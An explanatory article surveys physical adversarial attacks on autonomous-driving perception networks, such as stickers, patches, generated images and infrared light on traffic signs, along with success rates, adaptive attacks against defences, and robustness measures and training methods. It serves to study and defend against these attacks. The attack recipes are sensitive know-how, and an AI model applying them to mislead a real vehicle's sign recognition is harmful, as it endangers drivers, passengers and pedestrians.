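# Defences against adversarial misclassification in critical driving situations, and their limits

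## What is adversarial misclassification on the road?

Adversarial misclassification occurs when someone deliberately alters something in front of a neural network's sensor to make the network classify it wrongly. On the road, the target is usually a traffic sign, a vehicle or the road surface, and the attacker may use a sticker, a printed poster or projected light. The network may classify an altered stop sign as "speed limit 80", sometimes with a confidence close to 1, even though a person would still recognise it as a stop sign. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving rely on such networks to detect signs, lanes and other road users, so an error can make a car miss a junction or perform an emergency stop on a motorway.

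### From the camera frame to the brake

A car's camera produces a stream of frames, each a grid of numbers for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. The perception network is the neural network that turns these numbers, or data from radar or LiDAR (laser ranging), into labelled objects, signs and lanes. It must locate whatever may be an object and name it. In some systems, a detector draws a box around a sign, software crops the image to that box, and a classifier names the crop. Others locate and name objects in a single pass, as the popular YOLO family of detectors does. Either way, the output is a list. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents each entry as a box, a class label and a confidence score.

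The list goes to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. A typical tracker opens a track only after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses, so one bad frame rarely matters. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) stress that each stage takes its input from the one before with little human oversight. An error in perception can therefore change how the car steers, accelerates or brakes.

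A traffic scene is critical when a perception error leaves too little time or distance to avoid harm, a risk for which formal measures exist. In the simulations in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) needed about 15 metres to stop. At that speed, a camera that takes 20 frames a second takes one about every 67 centimetres, so the car gets about 45 frames in which to detect a stop sign between 45 and 15 metres away. If it first detects the sign correctly at 5 metres, it is too late to stop at the sign.

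### Where the confidence score comes from

A classifier first computes one raw score $z_c$ for every class $c$ it has learned. The softmax function then turns the $K$ raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the largest $p_c$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose the raw scores are 8 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit 80" and 2 for "keep right". The classifier outputs "stop" with a confidence of 0.991. If a sticker adds 10 to the "speed limit 80" score and leaves the others unchanged, the output becomes "speed limit 80" with a confidence of 0.993.

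Even when calculated correctly, softmax confidence reflects only how the raw scores compare with one another. It does not measure whether the image resembles the training data, and it reserves no probability for "none of these". Training teaches the network to separate the scores widely on ordinary photographs, but not to keep them close together on images unlike any it has seen. An attacker who can raise a wrong label's score far enough therefore also gets high confidence in that label.

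Besides class probabilities, many detectors output a box confidence, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) explain in *Seeing isn't Believing* that an object drops out of the detector's output if either its box confidence or its class probability falls below a threshold. An attacker can therefore make a sign disappear from the output by lowering only one of the two.

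### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the network gives a wrong answer. The usual definition, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, set out in their survey, treats it as an optimisation under a limit:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

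Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the network and $\delta$ the change. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the largest change to any single pixel value ($p=\infty$), the overall size of the change ($p=2$) or the number of values changed ($p=0$). This version is untargeted, since the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label, $y^*$, and minimises the loss for it.

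A change too faint to notice can be enough to cause a misclassification because its small effects add up across many pixel values. The gradient of the loss gives, for each value, the direction that makes the answer worse. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in that direction, the loss rises, to a first approximation, by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's magnitudes. For a colour image 224 pixels square, that sum has about 150,000 terms.

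On a road this recipe fails, because nobody outside the car can adjust every pixel, and the background changes with each metre. Physical attackers therefore give up the limit on strength and accept a limit on area. An adversarial patch is a printed area, such as a sticker, with a pattern optimised to mislead the network. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, describe the pasting with a mask, a grid that holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. With a transformation $t$ added for the way the camera happens to see the patch, the formula becomes

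$$x_{\text{adv}} = m_t \odot t(\delta) + (1 - m_t) \odot x$$

where $\delta$ is now the whole pattern, $m_t$ the mask moved to the same place and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the camera gets the pattern, and outside it the untouched scene.

A pattern optimised for a single photograph depends on exact pixel values, which change when the camera moves even slightly. Attackers get around this with a technique called Expectation over Transformation. They apply many random transformations, such as rotating the pattern, darkening it or making it appear nearer, and minimise the average loss across them. Details that help in only one view contribute almost nothing to the average, so the optimisation favours contrasts and shapes that push the model's score the same way in nearly every view. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) added blur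 and low resolution to the transformations to imitate a camera in a moving car.

This robustness lowers the attack's average success rate, though, because a single pattern has to work at every distance and works better at some than at others. When Wang, Luo and colleagues optimised a stop-sign patch in simulation for a narrow range of apparent sizes, it succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases on average over the distances they tried. When they optimised it for a wide range, it succeeded in 51.9 per cent.

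### A wrong label, a hidden object, an invented object

The car's behaviour depends on the form of the error. In one form, the detector finds the sign but gives it the wrong label. If a stop sign is misread as a speed limit, an automated car drives through the junction without stopping, while a simple assistance system shows its driver a limit that does not apply.

In a hiding attack, the network fails to detect an object or sign that is there. The planner then has nothing to react to, so the car carries on as if the road were clear. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, note that missing a stop sign can cause a collision at a junction, and that missing a 25 mph sign can endanger children near the road, since these signs usually stand in residential or school districts.

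An appearing attack makes the network detect something that is not there, and the danger is that the car brakes in response. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, which could cause a sudden slowdown and a rear-end collision. An attacker can place the pattern away from any real sign, such as on a billboard, the back of a van or a pedestrian's shirt.

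The distinction between appearing and hiding attacks matters for defences because reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Raising the threshold for reporting an object removes some false signs but also misses some real ones. Success against appearing attacks is therefore not evidence that a defence works against hiding attacks.

### The stop-sign stickers

Researchers reported in 2013 that tiny digital changes could mislead image classifiers, and others later photographed printed examples with a phone. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) then targeted a real stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2018. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), averages over real photographs as well as simulated views, favours colours that a printer can reproduce, and uses a mask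 to make the result look like graffiti.

They built two classifiers. One learned 17 kinds of US sign from a dataset called LISA. The other learned from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of labelled photographs of German signs that is still a standard test for attacks and defences. The team had no German stop sign available, so they substituted American ones. On unaltered test images, the first classifier was 91 per cent accurate and the second 95.7 per cent.

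To score the stickers, the team used an attack success rate. In general this is the share of attacked frames or trials in which the attack reaches its goal. Eykholt and colleagues counted images, and only those where the classifier got the clean sign right from the same spot:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of views with } f(c') = y^* \text{ and } f(c) = y}{\text{number of views with } f(c) = y}$$

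where $c$ shows the clean sign and $c'$ the sign with stickers. From 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), abstract black and white stickers turned the stop sign into "speed limit 45" every time for the LISA classifier. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, they did so in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. On the GTSRB classifier, where the target was "speed limit 80", the figures were 80 and 87.5 per cent.

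The GTSRB classifier assigned the false speed limit a confidence of up to 0.99. The LISA classifier, with the same style of sticker, assigned it only 0.37 to 0.79. Low confidence can therefore reveal some misclassifications, but not all.

The experiment showed less about cars than its fame suggests. The attack was white-box, so the attackers had full knowledge of the network. They also cropped the sign out of each image by hand, so no detector had to find it, and the network's output did not control a vehicle. When they cropped more or less at random, the stickers still caused misclassification in at least 90 per cent of cases, but produced the intended label in only 60 to 70 per cent.

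### What attacks achieve now

Later attacks targeted detectors. SIB, by Zhao and colleagues, made detectors miss real stop signs and report nonexistent ones at distances from 1 to 25 metres, with success rates of up to 92.4 per cent. FTE, by Jia and colleagues, made a YOLO v5 sign detector miss signs, report nonexistent ones and mislabel others, and two of its variants also worked on a 2021 production car. SysAdv, by Wang, Luo and colleagues, concentrated the optimisation on the distances at which the car must decide to brake. In simulation, the car overran the stop line in about 70 per cent of runs with SysAdv and in none with earlier attacks.

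DiffSign, a 2025 attack by Ma and colleagues, uses an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or logos but that detectors report as road signs. Outdoors, at up to 30 metres, it succeeded in 83.3 per cent of frames on average. The false speed limit worked in over 96 per cent of frames even at night, but the false stop sign worked in only 47.8 per cent at night. Of 121 people surveyed, 21 per cent took the images for a real sign. On production cars of two brands, the attack worked in 97 per cent of drives past a poster of the image.

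Attacks can also use light instead of paper. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning arm of infrared lamps on a traffic sign and misled 12 classifiers at up to 20 metres with a pattern that people cannot see. The attack works only at dusk or in darkness, against cameras without an infrared filter. One remedy they propose is to add a filter, but some driver-assistance cameras are sensitive to infrared so that they work at night.

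A success rate on one sign is too narrow a measure for detectors that must find everything in a scene, so researchers use average precision instead. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the minimum is commonly one half. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve, from 0 to 100 per cent, and mean average precision is its average over all classes.

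By that measure, AdvAD, the 2026 attack of Zhu and colleagues, cut the score of three detectors on everyday photographs to 28 per cent on average. Plain grey, white or random patches, which are the right comparison because any patch covers part of the object, left it at 50 to 56 per cent. AdvPatch, an older method, had already cut the score to 32 per cent, so AdvAD is only a small improvement. The paper shows pictures of its outdoor trials but gives no counts.

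### What the attacker knows

In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks full knowledge of the neural network. Yan and Yin divide such attacks by what the attacker can observe. In some, the attacker queries the network and sees its confidences, or only its labels. In others, the attacker optimises the pattern on a substitute network in the hope that it will also fool the target, which researchers call transfer. Car makers publish neither the structure nor the weights of their sign-recognition networks, so Wang, Xie and colleagues treat transfer as the realistic case. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot get into the car's internal network but can, like anyone else, walk up to a sign.

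A defence has to stop attackers who know the system well. Eykholt and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the network, partly because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a close copy of it from the car's own systems, and partly because future defences need to be measured against a strong opponent. Attackers may also know how the defence works, because it is hard to keep secrets in a product that anyone can buy and take apart. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack, and it is mathematically easy to set up. If the defence is a filter $D$ that cleans the image first, the attacker optimises against $f(D(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. If it is an alarm, the attacker adds a term to the loss that penalises setting it off. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against patches and found that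 adaptive attacks can get past them to a substantial degree.

Many encouraging results still come from the easier test, in which the attack isn't adapted to the defence. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary classifiers correctly named a real 35 mph sign with RP2 patches on it in 6 of 16 photographs, and the defended versions did so in 12 of 16. The patches came from attacks on other, fixed models, and the paper leaves attacks adapted to the defence for future work. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in a third of a second.

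## Which probability should be made small, and in which situations?

An attack success rate covers only signs that someone has attacked. Judging how much danger a defence removes also requires knowing how often cars encounter such signs and the consequences of misclassifying them. Papers on robustness report several probabilities, and a defence can greatly improve one while leaving another unchanged.

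### Worst-case error and probabilistic robustness

Worst-case error measures whether any allowed change to the image fools the network. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a budget $\epsilon$, it equals 1 if some change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$ makes $f(x+\delta) \ne y$, and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually estimate it by running a strong attack, but Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that a failed attack proves little, because another attack might still find a change that works.

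Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the answer stays correct under random disturbance. Stefan Webb and colleagues defined it in 2018. In the notation of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, it is

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim p}\big[s(x') < 0\big], \qquad s(x') = \max_{c \neq y}\big(z_c(x') - z_y(x')\big)$$

Here $p$ is a distribution over disturbed versions of $x$, such as $x$ plus uniform noise, and $s$ is the highest raw score of any wrong label minus the true label's raw score. The network is right when $s$ is negative. The definition doesn't fix $p$, so a figure for probabilistic robustness means little unless we know which noise it refers to.

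The two quantities can differ greatly. An attacker makes the small effects of changing each pixel value add up to a large change in the loss. Under random noise, most of these effects cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values. If all 150,000 values of a 224 × 224 colour image matter equally, the attacker's change moves the loss nearly 390 times as far as random noise of the same strength.

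Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trained a network that shows the gap in practice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. The network classified 93.8 per cent of test images correctly under random noise, but only 0.7 per cent under an attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel value.

Very high probabilistic robustness is hard to measure by plain sampling, which rarely hits a rare error. Webb's team used multi-level splitting, one of the estimators listed in Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025). It breaks the rare event into stages, such as the wrong label's score coming within 4 points of the true label's, then within 2, then equalling it. Each stage is common enough to sample given the one before, and multiplying their probabilities gives the error rate. If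 each of three stages has a 1 in 100 chance, the error rate is one in a million.

### Expected harm

Neither quantity includes the road. Expected harm does, as a sum over traffic scenes:

$$H = \sum_{s} r_s \, a_s \, q_s \, c_s$$

The rate $r_s$ is how often a car encounters scene $s$, for example per year. The factor $a_s$ is the chance that someone has placed an attack there, $q_s$ is the chance that such an attack produces an error confident enough for the car to act on, and $c_s$ is the average harm from that error, measured in injuries or money.

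Different people control these factors. An operator can lower $r_s$ by keeping automated cars off certain roads or limiting them to daylight. The chance of an attack, the hardest factor to estimate, depends on the attacker's motives and on how quickly the road authority cleans its signs. Defences in the perception network are meant to lower $q_s$. A misclassification does less harm if the car drives more slowly, keeps a longer gap or checks the sign against a map. For this reason, Zhao insists that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that a figure for the network alone can mislead.

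A defence can greatly reduce the average success rate of attacks but barely reduce the expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the signs a car meets are speed limits, where an error causes 1 unit of harm, and 10 per cent are stop signs, where it causes 100. Attacks are equally likely on both kinds of sign and succeed 80 per cent of the time. Halving the success rate on speed limits alone lowers the average to 44 per cent but reduces expected harm by only 4 per cent. Halving it on stop signs alone lowers the average only to 76 per cent but reduces expected harm by 46 per cent.

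Even that is optimistic, because $a_s$ can change in response to the defence. An attacker who wants to cause a crash may switch from well-protected stop signs to another sign that is dangerous to misread, such as a no-entry sign. The sum also leaves out errors on unaltered signs. Attacks are probably rare, but if a defence causes even a few extra errors on unaltered signs, the added risk is present on every journey.

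Estimating $q_s$ from laboratory figures is difficult. According to Zhao, the noise in the test has to match the conditions in which the system will operate, and a misclassification in the test has to correspond to a system failure. There have been some early attempts at this, but he considers a rigorous method an open problem.

### When a wrong label can still be corrected

Cost depends heavily on when the network recovers. A car travelling at speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $b$, stops within

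$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), a car travels 11.1 metres during a reaction time of 1 second and another 10.3 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so its stopping distance $d_{\text{stop}}$ is about 21 metres. For an error that keeps the car from stopping, the situation is critical once the distance left is shorter than $d_{\text{stop}}$. Before that point, a wrong label does no harm if the right one replaces it in time.

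Suppose a stop sign is first legible to the camera at 50 metres. The network can then misclassify the sign for 28.6 metres, or 2.6 seconds, and the car can still stop at the line. At 20 frames a second, that is 51 frames. If the network first classifies the sign correctly at 15 metres, the car reacts, brakes over the last 3.9 metres and crosses the line at about 32 km/h. If that happens at 10 metres, the car crosses the line before it begins to brake.

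All of this depends on the speed and the road surface. The stopping distance is 8 metres at 20 km/h and 63 metres at 80 km/h. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 32 metres to stop from 40 km/h. A fully automated car may react faster than a driver who has to notice a warning first. Wang, Luo and colleagues give 15 metres for 30 mph, which matches the formula for braking at 6 m/s² with no reaction time.

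This changes how many published tests should be interpreted. For example, Eykholt and colleagues photographed their stop sign from at most 12 metres away. With a reaction time of 1 second, a car that first recognises the sign at that distance can stop in time only if it is travelling at 27 km/h or less. Faster cars must recognise the sign from farther away, where it fills fewer pixels, and the photographs do not show whether the stickers work at those distances.

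Timing matters differently for other errors. A speed limit of 30 misread as 80 does more harm the longer it lasts, and correcting it helps at any moment. An invented stop sign can cause a rear-end collision, because a car braking at 6 m/s² loses 22 km/h in 1 second. If it brakes to a standstill and the car behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time of 1 second, the two collide unless the gap was at least 11 metres at 40 km/h or 33 metres at 120 km/h. An appearing attack may therefore need to last only a second or so, whereas a hiding attack has to last until the car is too close to stop.

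### Aiming training at the costly errors

Ordinary robust training treats every misclassification as equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) instead weights them with a cost matrix $C$, where $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when an attacker makes class $j$ look like class $k$. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, a car that reads a speed limit of 30 as 80 speeds up in a town, while one that reads 80 as 30 slows down, which is dangerous mainly when someone is close behind.

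Their training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \alpha \sum_{j}\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\log\Big(1+\sum_{k} C_{jk}\,e^{-J_k(x_i)}\Big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on $N$ clean images. The second term covers the classes with at least one costly confusion, and $N_j$ is the number of images in class $j$. $J_k(x_i)$ is a lower bound on the true label's raw score minus label $k$'s under any change within the budget. If the bound is positive, no allowed change can produce label $k$. Pairs with zero cost drop out of the sum, so the second term does not protect against those confusions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and protection.

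On handwritten digits, a network meant to protect all pairs equally did so very unevenly. The robustness proof failed for only 0.26 per cent of ones against being turned into nines, but for about 10 per cent of nines against being turned into fours. When Zhang and Evans penalised only the misclassification of fours as nines, the share of fours without a proof fell from 10.1 to 1.0 per cent. The gains were smaller when more pairs were penalised. With all confusions of even digits penalised, the share without a proof fell from 13.1 to 9.4 per cent.

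Zhang and Evans also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for vehicles that an attack turns into animals. The share of vehicle images without a proof that this couldn't happen fell from 12.1 to 8.0 per cent, and the error on clean images fell from 31.8 to 27.6 per cent. But a network that gets more than a quarter of clean images wrong is of no use in a car, and the attack could change each pixel value by only 2 of the 255 brightness steps, far less than a sticker does. Zhang and Evans describe their models as toys. The experiments do support the narrower idea that a short list of dangerous confusions is easier to protect against than all confusions at once.

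Making that list requires knowledge of both the network and the traffic. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021), in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, describe a method for the network part. They trained a classifier on the 43 sign classes of GTSRB, which allow 43 × 42 = 1,806 confusions. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the raw scores on the training images. They then measured the distance between each pair of distributions and put the closest quarter of the pairs in a "high vulnerability" group.

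The classifier misread 388 of 10,000 test images. Of these errors, 284 fell in the high group, 103 in the middle half and one in the lowest quarter. The pattern held when the team added noise, blur or changes in brightness and contrast. With noise, errors rose to 788, of which 564 were in the high group. An engineer could therefore find most of the likely confusions without any test images.

The ranking is a weaker guide to deliberate attacks, because it describes which signs a network tends to confuse without interference, while an attacker can push it towards any label. The stop-sign stickers made a network read a stop sign as a speed limit, although the two differ in shape and colour. The ranking also gives both directions of a pair the same value and ignores how serious each confusion would be in traffic. Agarwal and colleagues rank by similarity alone, so a harmless mix-up of two warning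 signs can rank above a rare but deadly one. A natural next step would be to multiply their vulnerability score by a measure of severity. That measure would have to vary with speed and distance, which a fixed matrix over labels does not allow.

### Training for random changes

Another group of methods tries to raise probabilistic robustness directly, without considering costs. Robey and colleagues observe that worst-case training adapts the whole network to a few rare changes. They choose a tolerance $\rho$, such as 1 per cent, and require only that the network be right for a share $1-\rho$ of random changes.

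That requirement is awkward to optimise, so they borrow a risk measure from finance, the conditional value at risk. It is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR} = \min_{\tau}\;\Big(\tau + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \tau,\,0)\big]\Big)$$

For each training image, the algorithm draws a batch of random changes and computes the loss $\ell$ under each one. It adjusts the threshold $\tau$ until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses lie above it, then updates the network using only those losses.

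On CIFAR-10 the method reached 93.8 per cent accuracy on clean images, against 94.4 for ordinary training and 84.4 for standard adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. It classified 88.6 per cent of test images correctly under at least 99 per cent of random changes, about six points above the best alternative. But its accuracy under attack was the 0.7 per cent mentioned above, compared with 47.1 per cent for adversarial training. Robey and colleagues also prove, for a simple model with two classes, that the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows, for any tolerance above zero. At zero tolerance the loss remains. Almost all the accuracy lost to worst-case protection therefore comes from guarding against a tiny share of possible changes, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

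Mu and Lim object to using a tolerance, both because someone has to justify choosing 1 per cent over 0.1 per cent and because no finite sample can confirm that an image meets it. A second number is therefore needed to state the confidence that it does. The sampling problem arises at the sample sizes in use. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir draw 100 random changes per image. An image that truly fails 3 per cent of the time would show at most one failure in those draws about one time in five, and so appear to meet a tolerance of 1 per cent.

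Probabilistic Adversarial Training, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir published in September 2026, combines attacks with random sampling. Its theory begins with a simple bound. The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. Whenever the network is fooled, $p_y$ is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It follows that

$$\text{PR}(x) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[-\log p_y(x')\big]}{\log 2}$$

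If the average loss under noise is 0.07, at most about 10 per cent of random changes can fool the network. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the guaranteed minimum share of changes that do not fool it.

To find informative samples, the method starts from an image of pure noise and takes 100 small steps. Each step moves towards the original photograph and towards a higher loss, with a little fresh noise added. The samples this produces are far more hostile than random ones, so the method corrects for that by giving sample $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, the weight

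$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\beta \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta \ell_j}}$$

Extreme attacks therefore get less weight. In theory $\beta$ should equal 0.42, the strength with which the sampling steps favour a high loss. With this value and many samples per image, training would amount to using plain random noise. In practice the team draws one sample per image and sets $\beta$ to 0.001, because larger values can reduce the weights of the hard images almost to zero.

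The gains in probabilistic robustness are consistent across the tables but mostly small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, 80.6 per cent of answers stayed correct under the strongest noise tested, against 77.0 per cent for standard adversarial training and 78.8 per cent for the best other method. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a larger network reached 67.1 per cent, against 59.0 per cent for standard adversarial training and 66.5 per cent for the best other method. But accuracy under attack fell, on CIFAR-10 from 45.8 per cent with standard adversarial training to 32.5 per cent.

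The weighting may contribute little. With $\beta$ at 0.001, a sample with a loss of 10 gets 99.1 per cent of the weight of a sample with a loss of 1, so the weights are nearly equal. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report that removing the weights lowered the larger network's score on CIFAR-100 by 3.1 points but made no difference for ResNet-18 on the same images. They give one figure per model and no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell whether such differences are due to chance. None of the tests used driving images.

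### What PRBench found

Most papers introducing these methods used their own measures and compared them with few alternatives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, *PRBench*, of 229 models covering 13 training methods, seven image collections and ten network designs. Their main finding is that adversarial training, which targets the worst case, usually also gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it. Training on random changes, however, gave almost no protection against strong attacks.

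The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent except for the last column. A correctly classified image is "stable" if the network still classifies it correctly under at least 99 per cent of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth column is clean accuracy multiplied by the stable share.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest attack | Stable, of correct images | Correct and stable, of all images | Average robustness at noise 0.12, of correct images | Seconds per pass over the data |
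|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 47.1 | 3 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.2 | about 0 | 94.9 | 89.4 | 70.5 | 3 |
| Worst share of random changes (Robey and colleagues) | 89.9 | about 0 | 92.6 | 83.2 | 68.3 | 61 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 | 46.3 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 94.9 | 30 |
| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.4 | 44.0 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.5 | 160 |

AT-PR, the hybrid, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the altered image surrounded by the widest region of errors. It stays more accurate on clean images than standard adversarial training does, but takes five times as long.

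The ranking of training methods depends partly on which images are counted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly to begin with, and criticise Robey's team for including the rest, arguing that a network that is consistently wrong is not robust. For a driver, though, a sign misread without any noise is an error like any other. Over all images, training on plain random noise does better at a noise level of 0.03, with 89.4 per cent of answers correct against 82.2 for standard adversarial training. At four times that noise level, adversarial training does better by either count, with 79.5 per cent correct over all images against 66.4 for training on random noise.

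The figures also allow a rough calculation of expected harm. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training adds 11 errors per 100 clean images and prevents 46 per 100 attacked ones. If every error did the same harm, adversarial training would reduce the total only if more than 19 per cent of all images were under attack. If one image in 1,000 is under attack, an error under attack has to be about 240 times as harmful as an ordinary one for adversarial training to reduce expected harm. The difference could be that large, because attackers choose dangerous places, while many ordinary errors last a single frame. But the accuracy lost on clean images can easily outweigh the protection gained, and sign classifiers would need their own figures.

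Zhang, Wang and colleagues cautiously hypothesise from their results that separate training for probabilistic robustness may be of little practical use. Probabilistic Adversarial Training, published ten months later, beats the older methods on random noise by giving up protection against attacks, which is a poor trade-off for this inquiry.

### An attacker does not draw at random

The main objection to probabilistic robustness in this setting is that an attacker who wants to cause a crash does not choose a sticker at random. A network that withstands 99.99 per cent of random changes can fail every time against someone who searches for the remaining 0.01 per cent. Zhao accepts that the two kinds of measure therefore have different uses, and links worst-case measures to security against malicious people and probabilistic ones to reliability in ordinary operation.

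Defenders of the probabilistic view have a reply. A physical attacker chooses the pattern but cannot choose exactly what reaches the camera, because distance, light, angle and motion blur change it from frame to frame. Both sides are partly right, and one formula can hold both points:

$$q_s = \max_{\delta}\; \Pr_{t \sim T_s}\Big[f\big(m_t \odot t(\delta) + (1-m_t)\odot x\big) \neq y\Big]$$

The maximum is over the printed pattern $\delta$ because the attacker chooses it, and the probability is over the transformation $t$ because it varies at random across the range of views $T_s$ that occur in the scene. Attackers already optimise something close to this when they use Expectation over Transformation.

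Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, provide the general theory. Instead of fixing one distribution of noise, they take a set of permitted distributions and report the lowest probabilistic robustness across the set. They prove that this value lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set contains every possible distribution, including those that produce one exact change with certainty, the value equals worst-case robustness. The dispute is then about how precisely an attacker can control the image that reaches the network. An attacker who can alter the camera's data directly has full control, while one who relies on printed images has less.

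Experiments suggest that adversarial patterns remain effective after printing. In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a patch's success rate fell by only about a quarter when it had to work over a wide range of apparent sizes. Eykholt's stickers still worked in most frames filmed from a moving car, and the optimised patches of Zhu and colleagues did far more damage than random ones. Blur from distance and light makes an error probable rather than certain, but still far more probable than random sampling would suggest.

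The attacker can also influence $T_s$. They can put a sticker on a sign at the end of a long straight road, where the car gets a steady, frontal view of it, or use a projector at night, when it works best. The pattern only has to succeed over the stretch where the car must decide whether to brake. An average over all distances, including the last few metres, can therefore understate the danger.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the lowest robustness over a set of noise distributions by training a small network to generate noise from a mixture of bell curves that causes as many errors as possible within the budget. On three standard image collections, this gave lower robustness than the usual fixed noise. A mixture with few components cannot represent every distribution, so the true minimum may be lower. Their noise covers the whole image, whereas a version for the road would have to search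 over printable patches and realistic views.

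## Does training against known attacks protect against new ones?

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. It protects fairly well against attacks that resemble those used in training, but often fails against other patterns or on other objects. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses no attacks in training and instead keeps changing the network.

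### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form, which nests one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that attack produces.

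The inner search usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the budget and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then cuts any total change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, within a budget of 8 out of 255.

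The algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image, as it would for a clean one. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the direction that lowers the loss at the worst possible change to the image also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

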